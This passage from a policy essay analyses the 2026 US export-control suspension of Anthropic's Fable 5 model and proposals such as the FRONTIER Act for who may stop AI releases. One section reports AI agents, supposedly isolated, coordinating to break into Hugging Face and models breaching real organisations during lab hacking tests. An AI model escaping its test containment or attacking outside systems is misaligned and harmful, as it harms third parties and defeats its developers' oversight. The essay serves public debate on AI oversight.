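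Anthropic could make a weaker claim, that an unclear standard discourages releases. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might hesitate to launch its next model for fear of a similar order. But OpenAI kept releasing models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Publishing a threshold would reduce this uncertainty and still let officials stop a dangerous model.

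### What reasons, evidence and review add

A good process treats the developer fairly and also helps officials avoid mistakes. If officials give their reason in writing, the developer knows which claim to test. If they also share their evidence, the developer can repeat the work behind it, look for misuse in its own records and compare other models. An outside reviewer can then check both sides, since the developer wants to keep its product on sale and officials may not want to admit an error.

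Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence in June, yet it said that same night that other models had the same level of capability. Officials should not have accepted this claim on Anthropic's word alone, but they could have asked for the results and had CAISI repeat the comparison within days.

The earlier example shows how much such a check could save. Suppose officials receive ten warnings, of which two are real. If they stop every model for 18 days instead of testing each claim in the first two, they hold each of the eight harmless models 16 days longer than necessary. At $50 million a day, the extra days cost $6.4 billion in total. A reviewer who got one case in ten wrong, in either direction, would still save about $4.6 billion after counting the harm from wrongly cleared models.

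Review can also expose a bad motive. In August a federal district court ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September. Both rulings came months after the designation, so ordinary litigation would have been much too slow to correct an 18-day stop.

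Officials can reply that an emergency leaves no time for a hearing. In the example, if the chance of real uplift is 20%, holding a two-day hearing before stopping the release would expose the public to $160 million of expected harm. Stopping the release first would cost $100 million, so officials should do that. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm during the hearing falls to $80 million, so they should hear the developer first.

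This reply is sound if a review follows quickly. An emergency order could expire after two or three days unless officials showed an independent reviewer that the danger was still large enough to justify keeping the model offline. The reviewer could see classified evidence in private, and the developer could at least learn which technique it had to address. A short deadline might let a dangerous model back online if testing took longer than expected, so the reviewer would need the power to extend the order.

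The government was poorly prepared to weigh the risk against the costs in June. The president's executive order of 2 June had invited developers to submit models for safety review, but according to The Decoder, that process was apparently not ready when Lutnick's directive arrived. The directive had no end date, so officials had no deadline for showing that the risk still outweighed the costs.

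## Does export-control law fit access to an AI model?

Export-control law fits a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, much better than a customer's use of the model over the internet. Anthropic's customers never received Fable 5's weights, so the order depended on treating a foreigner's access to the running model as an export. Commerce had advised companies for years that remote access to software is not an export. But companies have few quick ways to challenge such an order under the law, and the one customer that sued dropped its case when access returned.

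### A licence requirement sent by letter

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls an item by adding it to a public list, so every exporter can see what needs a licence and for which countries. BIS can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for certain exports. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

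Sending a letter is also a simpler process than granting a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Commerce does not need their formal agreement to send a letter, as Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, explained in the July testimony reported by S&P Global. Commerce could therefore require Anthropic to apply for a licence without the formal agreement of the departments that would review the application.

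One of the two legal authorities Lutnick cited in the 12 June letter was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, including by informing a single person. However, according to the text on FindLaw, this power covers only technology that the government has already identified through a separate process. In that process, several departments must invite public comment and consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would work.

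In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a bipartisan letter of 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had followed this process. Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review, which suggests that the department had not followed the process for these two models. Departments may have identified a broader category of AI technology earlier, but Commerce has not pointed to one.

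The other authority was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It doesn't require earlier identification. BIS can require a licence for "specific exports" of any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The countries listed in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* include Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The users include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

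This authority matches the danger Lutnick described, and Commerce appears to need only a risk that such a service would get the model, not evidence of what the service would do with it. The difficulty is the order's breadth. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding a risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce could reply that limiting the order to Russia would be useless because a Russian service might use a front company in Cyprus. That justifies looking beyond the named countries, but it is hard to read "specific exports" as covering every export to every foreigner.

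The choice of authority also made a licence hard to get, because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. That presumption is sensible for a customer like the GRU, but the letter as written seems to have applied it to a Canadian law firm as well.

### Why a limit on foreigners stopped everyone

The letter's term "foreign person" includes everyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and organisations not incorporated in the United States. A German engineer working in California on a visa is a foreign person, and under the deemed-export rule, giving her controlled source code there counts as exporting it to Germany.

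A company can estimate where its users are from their internet addresses, but an address does not show citizenship. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. Even a check that caught 99% of foreign users would have missed 100,000 of every 10 million, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties.

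Reddie notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. The company might have been able to preserve access for some American businesses by requiring them to check their own staff. But those businesses would have had to lock out their foreign employees until 26 June, when Lutnick exempted the foreign staff of approved organisations.

The rule is easier to apply inside a laboratory, where an employer knows its workers' nationalities, but it can be counterproductive even there. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned that controlling the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

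### Is using a model an export?

Suppose a lawyer in Canada asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract. Her text goes to Anthropic's servers, where the model processes it and returns a summary. She never sees the model's weights, design or source code. To call this an export of Fable 5, Commerce has to show that her access amounts to a transfer or "release" of the model.

Earlier guidance points the other way. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside export controls when the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies relied on the opinions widely and that BIS still had them on its website in June. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

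The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power. It is suggestive evidence, but legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The government has a more practical argument. Dilyn Loveless, an export-control lawyer, points out that the rules have always covered intangible technology and software, and argues that officials who fear a release can reasonably stop it first and settle the technical details later (Loveless, 2026, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*). A foreign intelligence service that gets a working exploit does not care whether it holds a copy of the model or only uses one. This argument supports controlling access,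 but it does not establish that Congress has given Commerce the power to do so.

Commerce might also argue that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, and officials could quote Anthropic's own frequent warnings about this against it. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If sharing object code doesn't count as releasing the source, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should turn access to a model into a release. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on one lawyer's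 summary.

A third theory treats the model's answers as the export. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this could arguably include answers that help an attacker. The theory has the advantage that an answer does cross the border. But it fits only some answers, such as a browser exploit sent to a foreign spy, and not others, such as a contract summary sent to Canada. Lutnick's letter also named the two models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help develop or use.

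Rozenshtein argues that Commerce could justify blocking all foreign use on this theory only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The legal case for the whole order would then depend on the same disputed fact as the security case.

Commerce would have had a stronger legal case for controlling the model's weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The Biden administration had put certain model weights on the control list in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, but the formal repeal came only in November 2026. Harvard Law Review treats the May announcement as the rescission itself, and therefore considers that route closed. Reviving the control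 on weights would still not have restricted customers' access to the model, because customers never receive the weights.

Two of Anthropic's possible defences also conflict. The regulations exempt software that its maker has published widely, and Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for a product as popular as Fable 5. But Anthropic's best argument is that customers never obtain the model, which would make it hard to claim that Anthropic has published it to them.

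### Notice, reasons and court review

American agencies normally have to announce a new rule, take comments and defend it in court if someone claims it is arbitrary. Congress exempted functions under the export-control act from the general federal requirements for rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, apart from two exceptions in the act's enforcement provisions (section 4821, reproduced in FindLaw's *Administrative procedure*).

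Anthropic therefore had no general right to advance notice or a hearing, and could not bring the usual claim that an agency had acted arbitrarily. Section 744.22(b) requires BIS to tell the company that it needs a licence, but does not require it to disclose its evidence or set an end date. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who read the letter before it became public, described it as mostly "a bunch of legalese" (Bullock (2026), in *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*).

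A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it, or that the order violates the Constitution. Its best statutory argument is probably that Commerce skipped the identification process in section 4817. That process requires public comment, and the general exemption doesn't remove the requirement because it is part of the export-control act itself. Commerce would answer that section 744.22(b) gave it enough authority on its own. A court would then have to decide whether access to a model is an export, because both authorities depend on that.

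Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. The legal-technology company argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. The case therefore produced no ruling against Commerce, which can make the same argument again.

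Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some controls to preserve the free flow of ideas. This protection limits the president's sanctions powers, and section 4817 also bars Commerce from using its emerging-technology power on anything the same provision covers. Harvard Law Review is therefore only partly right that the export regulations lack this limit. If Legion's argument succeeded, it could defeat the use of section 4817, one of the two authorities in Lutnick's letter. The other, section 744.22, has no matching exception.

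Kessler told the House committee that the June order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said this kind of assessment was CAISI's job. An evaluation by technical experts would be a much better basis than Amazon's warning alone, but Commerce did not have to show the evaluation to Anthropic.

### The encryption precedent

The US government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s is the closest earlier case. Until late 1996, the government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer that tried a billion a second would test them all in about 18 minutes. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in the United States and a weaker version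 abroad.

Companies in other countries undermined the controls by selling strong encryption without American restrictions. American firms lost customers, while foreigners could still protect their messages. The code was also easy to move abroad. Volunteers in Europe rebuilt the encryption program PGP by scanning its source code from printed books, which Americans could export freely.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court after officials told him he needed a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing system was unconstitutional, partly because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no assurance of a prompt decision or court review. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so more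 judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before they ruled. A different appeals court held later that year that source code is protected speech.

EFF, the digital-rights group that supported Bernstein, argues against the June order on the grounds that restricting AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as restricting encryption, and that export controls without clear standards are especially easy to abuse. EFF wrongly attributes the controls on Fable 5 to an executive order, but its criticism applies equally to Lutnick's letter, which had no end date and no published test for lifting it. The appeals panel found similar faults in the encryption rules.

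The panel objected to those faults because officials were licensing expression. Bernstein wanted to publish code that other mathematicians could read, whereas Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret and sells access to the model. The government could argue that it was restricting what the model does, not an idea that Anthropic wanted to express. Users have a better free-speech claim because they write to Fable 5 and receive information from it, but courts have not settled how far that protects access to a commercial AI service. An order that blocked only working exploits would be much easier to defend than one that also blocked contract summaries.

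A hosted model is also easier to control than encryption software. The think tank R Street argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That explains why the encryption controls failed, since nobody could recall a program once someone had copied it. But Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off, and the company did so within hours. R Street's objection is much stronger for open-weight models, which people can download and copy.

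Foreign availability was also greater for encryption than for the best AI models. In the 1990s, buyers could get encryption products abroad that were as good as the American ones, whereas substitutes for the best models lagged by several months at building advanced exploits. The comparison with encryption is stronger for the routine flaw-finding in Amazon's report.

### The voluntary order of 2 June

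Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set out a voluntary approach. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The head of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners.

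Section 3(c) of the order says that part of the order cannot be used to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios credits David Sacks with getting a licensing regime rejected, which he feared would let the largest laboratories shape regulation in their favor.

The June letter contradicted this policy but probably didn't violate the order. Section 3(c) only says that the order itself creates no power to require licences, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no legal rights against the government, so Anthropic could not have sued to enforce it. Whether the letter was lawful therefore depends on the export-control act.

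The policy conflict was still serious. Officials imposed a compulsory licence seven weeks before the 1 August deadline for setting up the voluntary process, when developers could not yet expect a working alternative. The president had also told agencies to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, but the letter cut defenders off from Mythos 5.

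In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the June process. Developers may still decline to submit a model under the executive order, but those that decline now have to consider the risk of a letter like the one Anthropic received.

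### What changed by December

On 15 November, BIS (2026) took a clearer step towards controlling remote access by announcing a rule that covers computing power rather than models. The rule took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the advanced chips they are not allowed to buy.

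A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre that will give companies based in China, Macau or other listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, as BIS measures it, and BIS can also impose the requirement by notifying a particular company directly, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also cover chips that a data centre already owns if it starts serving those customers.

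The November rule fits export-control law better than the June letter did, because it applies to chips that suppliers export and to named groups of customers. It also has a published threshold and a 60-day comment period. Its legal basis is still disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The bill was still a proposal in November.

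BIS now claims that its limits on renting chips to Chinese companies have applied since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If BIS is right, companies that relied on a narrower reading of the limits may have been breaking the law for three years. A developer that relies on the old advisory opinions about remote software faces a similar risk.

The rule may also affect some uses of AI models. Suppliers need a licence when customers use remote computing power above the limit to train or supply models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This requirement is still far narrower than treating every foreigner's prompt as an export.

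Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could control models through 0Y521, an existing temporary category on its control list, once it has identified the technical capabilities that concern it. Every developer could see the threshold in a published entry, which would also apply to rival models. But if the entry covered only the models themselves, Commerce would still have to show that letting someone use one is an export.

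## Who should decide whether a model is released?

Developers know their models best and can repair them fastest, so they should make most release decisions. But a developer profits from a release while other people suffer the harm from an attack, and competition gives it a reason to hurry. So someone else needs the power to stop a dangerous release. US officials used such a power in June with almost no published standard or review, and in late October Congress was still considering a bill with better rules.

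### The case for developer control

A developer can study a model for months before release, and afterwards it has the usage records and staff to act on a warning. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It trained the classifier that ended the June dispute in under three weeks, and it has since promised round-the-clock monitoring of the channels for reporting serious jailbreaks. An official who finds a weakness can only ask the developer to repair it or order the developer to stop.

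The officials involved in June were also losing technical staff. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Sriram Krishnan, an architect of the administration's AI policy, and the head of policy for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were both about to leave. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were quarrelling over how involved the Treasury should be. Sources also said that Lutnick had once been out of favour, partly because he did not firmly grasp his own department's jurisdiction.

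Anonymous colleagues may have their own motives for making this complaint, but it is consistent with the impossible demand for unbreakable guardrails that Herrera and Nolan found in press accounts.

The government as a whole has expertise, since the NSA and CAISI both employ people who test models. The weakness in June was that officials could act on those testers' findings without first showing them to an outsider. Better staffing and a rule requiring officials to disclose such evidence would fix much of the problem without giving developers the final say.

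Developers also argue that they need stable rules. A company planning a launch months ahead can run any test that officials have published, but it cannot prepare for an unpublished standard that it learns about in a phone call. This argument supports clear rules more than it supports developer control, because developers also change their safeguards and withdraw old models when it suits them.

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

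Developers also fear that officials will use a security power to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic can cite its dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The label barred the armed forces from using the models, and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Herrera and Nolan write that no American business had received the label before.

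Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, thinks the administration increases the pressure each time Anthropic refuses a request. Sacks denies that the Pentagon dispute had any part in the June order, but his earlier remarks make him an unreliable source on this point. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated dangers to get rules that suited it, and he had already called the company "woke".

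Other facts support his denial. Relations had improved by April, when the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped reopen contact with Anthropic because she shared Bessent's concern about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Amazon raised the alarm in June, although it had billions invested in Anthropic. It went to Bessent, whom one of Axios's sources considered "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who has openly disdained the company. Officials also lifted the June order after 18 days, while the supply chain label was still in force in September.

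The label is therefore weak evidence that the June order was a punishment. It is better evidence that officials may use a security power against a company that refuses their terms, because the district court found retaliation. The appeals court's later ruling leaves room for doubt, however.

Leaving release decisions to developers would not remove this danger. The supply chain label restricted what the government and its contractors could buy, and officials could have imposed it without any power over releases. Published reasons and quick court review would protect a disfavoured company better than developer control would.

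### The case against developer control

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $3 billion and benefit customers by another $2 billion, but would carry a 10% chance of attacks that cost other people $60 billion. The expected harm is $6 billion, which is more than the $5 billion total benefit, so the model should not be released. If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of any damage, through lawsuits and lost reputation, its expected loss is $600 million and it still gains from the release. It would hold back only if it expected to bear more than half of the damage.

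These numbers are invented, but a real developer would probably bear only a small share of the damage, because the victim of a break-in rarely knows which model the attacker used and so could seldom make its developer pay. This biases developers towards release. Officials have the opposite bias, so neither side's judgement of the risk is neutral.

Developers also lack some of the relevant information. Anthropic can see what its users ask for, while an intelligence agency may know which foreign service is looking for a way around the model's safeguards. Agencies can share some of this with a developer's cleared staff, but they are unlikely to share everything, especially with a company they distrust.

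Competition makes it harder for a cautious developer to act alone. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic had a respectable reason for the February change. If it paused while a rival with weaker safeguards kept going, customers would move to the rival and attackers would lose little. But if every developer reasons this way, none of them will pause. The change is good evidence that voluntary promises weaken under competition, even at a company that has made caution part of its public identity. It is not evidence that Anthropic released Fable 5 carelessly. Two months after the change, the company kept Mythos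 Preview from the public, and it launched Fable 5 with safeguards strict enough to annoy many users.

By September the heads of the leading laboratories were asking for help with this problem. Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to develop new capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the calls two days later, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture suggests one possible answer, which is that large companies may want rules that inconvenience them but can ruin smaller ones.

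### When laboratories' own agents attacked outsiders

Events in July 2026 weakened developers' claim to know their models best. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

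On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. Some of the tests dated from April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems.

Both companies designed the tests and chose the safeguards, and in both cases a model reached real targets. A developer that can lose track of its own agents should not be the only judge of whether its controls work. The companies investigated and disclosed what had happened, but only after the break-ins had affected outside victims.

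The incidents give less support to the June order. None of them required a jailbreak or a public product, so taking a model off sale would not have prevented them. They are also weak evidence about Fable 5's classifiers, which screen customers' requests. They are stronger evidence for supervising how laboratories test and use their own models, which a rule limited to public releases would not cover.

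### What Anthropic and the administration both accept

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In its post on Fable 5's return, it also asked for "strong regulation", written by Congress or regulators, that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

The administration rejected licensing in the order of 2 June. Ten days later, Lutnick's letter effectively created a licensing regime, according to Axios. By the autumn, the company was asking for binding rules and the president was resisting them.

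The two sides disagreed more about whether Amazon's finding justified stopping the release, and how officials should have acted, than about whether the state may ever stop one. They also disagree about how much discretion officials should have. Officials can use a vague threat of intervention to win cooperation from every developer, while developers want to know in advance what would trigger intervention. Rostoum asks who decides that a security threat is serious enough, on what quality of evidence and through what process.

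### Comparing the designs

Several schemes answer those questions differently. Some were in force by late 2026, while others were still proposals in Congress.

| Scheme | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Standard for stopping it | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter, as used in June | CAISI and the NSA, according to officials | Commerce Department | Unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Very limited |
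| Voluntary testing by CAISI | CAISI and other agencies | Developer | Developer's own judgement | None needed |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the laboratory | Developer | Developer's own judgement | None needed |
| EU AI Act | European Commission or experts it appoints | Commission, for the EU market | Breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | EU courts |
| Warner bill | NSA, from at least 21 days before release | Developer, once the NSA has had access | Developer's own judgement | Seven days to comply before enforcement |
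| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers licensed by Commerce | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then federal court |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not settled | Federal government | Model judged unsafe | Federal court |

CAISI's testing formally leaves the release decision with the developer. But CAISI belongs to the department that sent the June letter, so a developer that ignored a serious warning from CAISI would be taking a risk.

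Embedded evaluators might notice a problem earlier than any agency. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could have noticed that a test was badly configured before the agents reached a real target. But these evaluators work at the company's invitation and have no legal power to stop anything.

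Of several recent state laws on AI safety, Illinois's SB 315 is the one that requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). An audit can establish whether a company's controls work as it claims, but it stops a release only if the company acts on the result or a law gives someone else the power to act on it.

The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the tests give serious grounds for concern, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But no developer needs the Commission's permission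 to launch, so these powers mostly matter after a model is on the market.

US Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, for testing at least 21 days before release. The NSA could then offer security guidance, which the bill calls voluntary, so a developer that had given access could still release the model after a bad test result.

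A developer that skipped that step would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day, or about 0.1% of what Anthropic earned each day in the first half of 2026. Warner would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members from several agencies and from outside government, to determine which capabilities pose a serious risk. Members would need top-secret clearances and could include experts from AI companies. That would partly solve the problem of classified evidence, because some technical experts outside government could examine it.

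Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the tests. One of them, Ted Cruz, described the work as concerning biological and nuclear threats, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover a hacking risk like the one alleged in June.

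### How the FRONTIER Act would have applied in June

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. The bill divides developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model.

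A catastrophic risk must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For a cyberweapon, the model must also have given help "not otherwise publicly available", so marginal uplift is part of the legal test. Anthropic reported that weaker, publicly available models could match Amazon's results. If so, those results alone would probably not have justified an order, and officials would have had to show that the same bypass could unlock something more dangerous.

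The danger Lutnick named does not fit this definition well. A foreign intelligence service that used a model to steal secrets might do great damage to national security without killing anyone or destroying property. The bill's procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but a future secretary could issue an export-control letter and say it rested on different grounds. To prevent a repeat of June, Congress will have to say whether the new procedure replaces those letters too.

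The procedure would have helped Anthropic more than the definition. Under the US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, set a timetable for compliance, and specify what would end the restriction and any repair that would be enough. The Secretary could also restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access. In June he could have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique while leaving the rest of Fable 5 online.

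The time limits are generous to the government. A provisional order could last 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June order. A final order could add 90 days, so a model could be offline for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. The developer could request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. But *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter by the commentator Amuse on X, notes that the bill constrains judicial review of provisional orders. Because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, a shorter limit on it would be safer.

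The Secretary would also keep a lot of personal discretion. He would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but would not need that official's agreement. He would have to prepare a technical assessment only if he had already published methods for making one. He could still issue a politically motivated order, although he would have to defend it with written facts.

The verifiers may not be fully independent either. The companies they examine would hire them, and Commerce would license them, so they could have reasons to please both. The bill would also protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A careless verifier might therefore lose its licence but would rarely have to pay for the damage. However, the bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the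 industry.

Amuse on X objects that if only a few firms qualified as verifiers and each had a long queue, the shortage could do "the work a ban would have done." Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers compulsory government review because he thinks outside audits alone are not enough. Government testers would not depend on a developer's fees, but his approach could again let the same body test a model and decide whether to block it, as in June. It would be better to let one body test and another decide, and to publish enough of the results for outsiders to check both the test and the decision.

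The bill was still far from passing in the autumn. On 17 September, Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could combine the bill with others in time for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks, and Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it targets. Companies would then have one set of rules instead of several, but Illinois would lose its audits even if the federal replacement were weaker.

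### What the September accord adds

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It commits each company to four layers of oversight:

- **Internal controls** that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
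- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **A board committee** that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it deals with the summer's incidents more directly than a rule about releases would. It also makes caution, such as paying for an outside audit, less of a competitive disadvantage for a company if its main rivals have promised to do the same.

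But nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord or use it to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the text says only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

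The companies also have wide freedom to choose who checks them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow task and publish a favourable result. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but the gap is clear from the accord's wording. California has begun to address this gap with laws, signed in October, that create a process for validating AI auditors.

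The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on common standards, which could eventually make their audits comparable. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued the companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of AI development. A law that set the standard would avoid much of this problem because the rivals would not have to negotiate it among themselves.

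If the accord had been in force in June, Amazon's report would have gone to Anthropic's internal team and perhaps to a committee of its board. Directors would have reviewed the finding more formally, but they answer to a company that gains from keeping its product on sale. The accord would have given officials no new right to see the evidence or overrule the directors.

### The Super Intelligence Force

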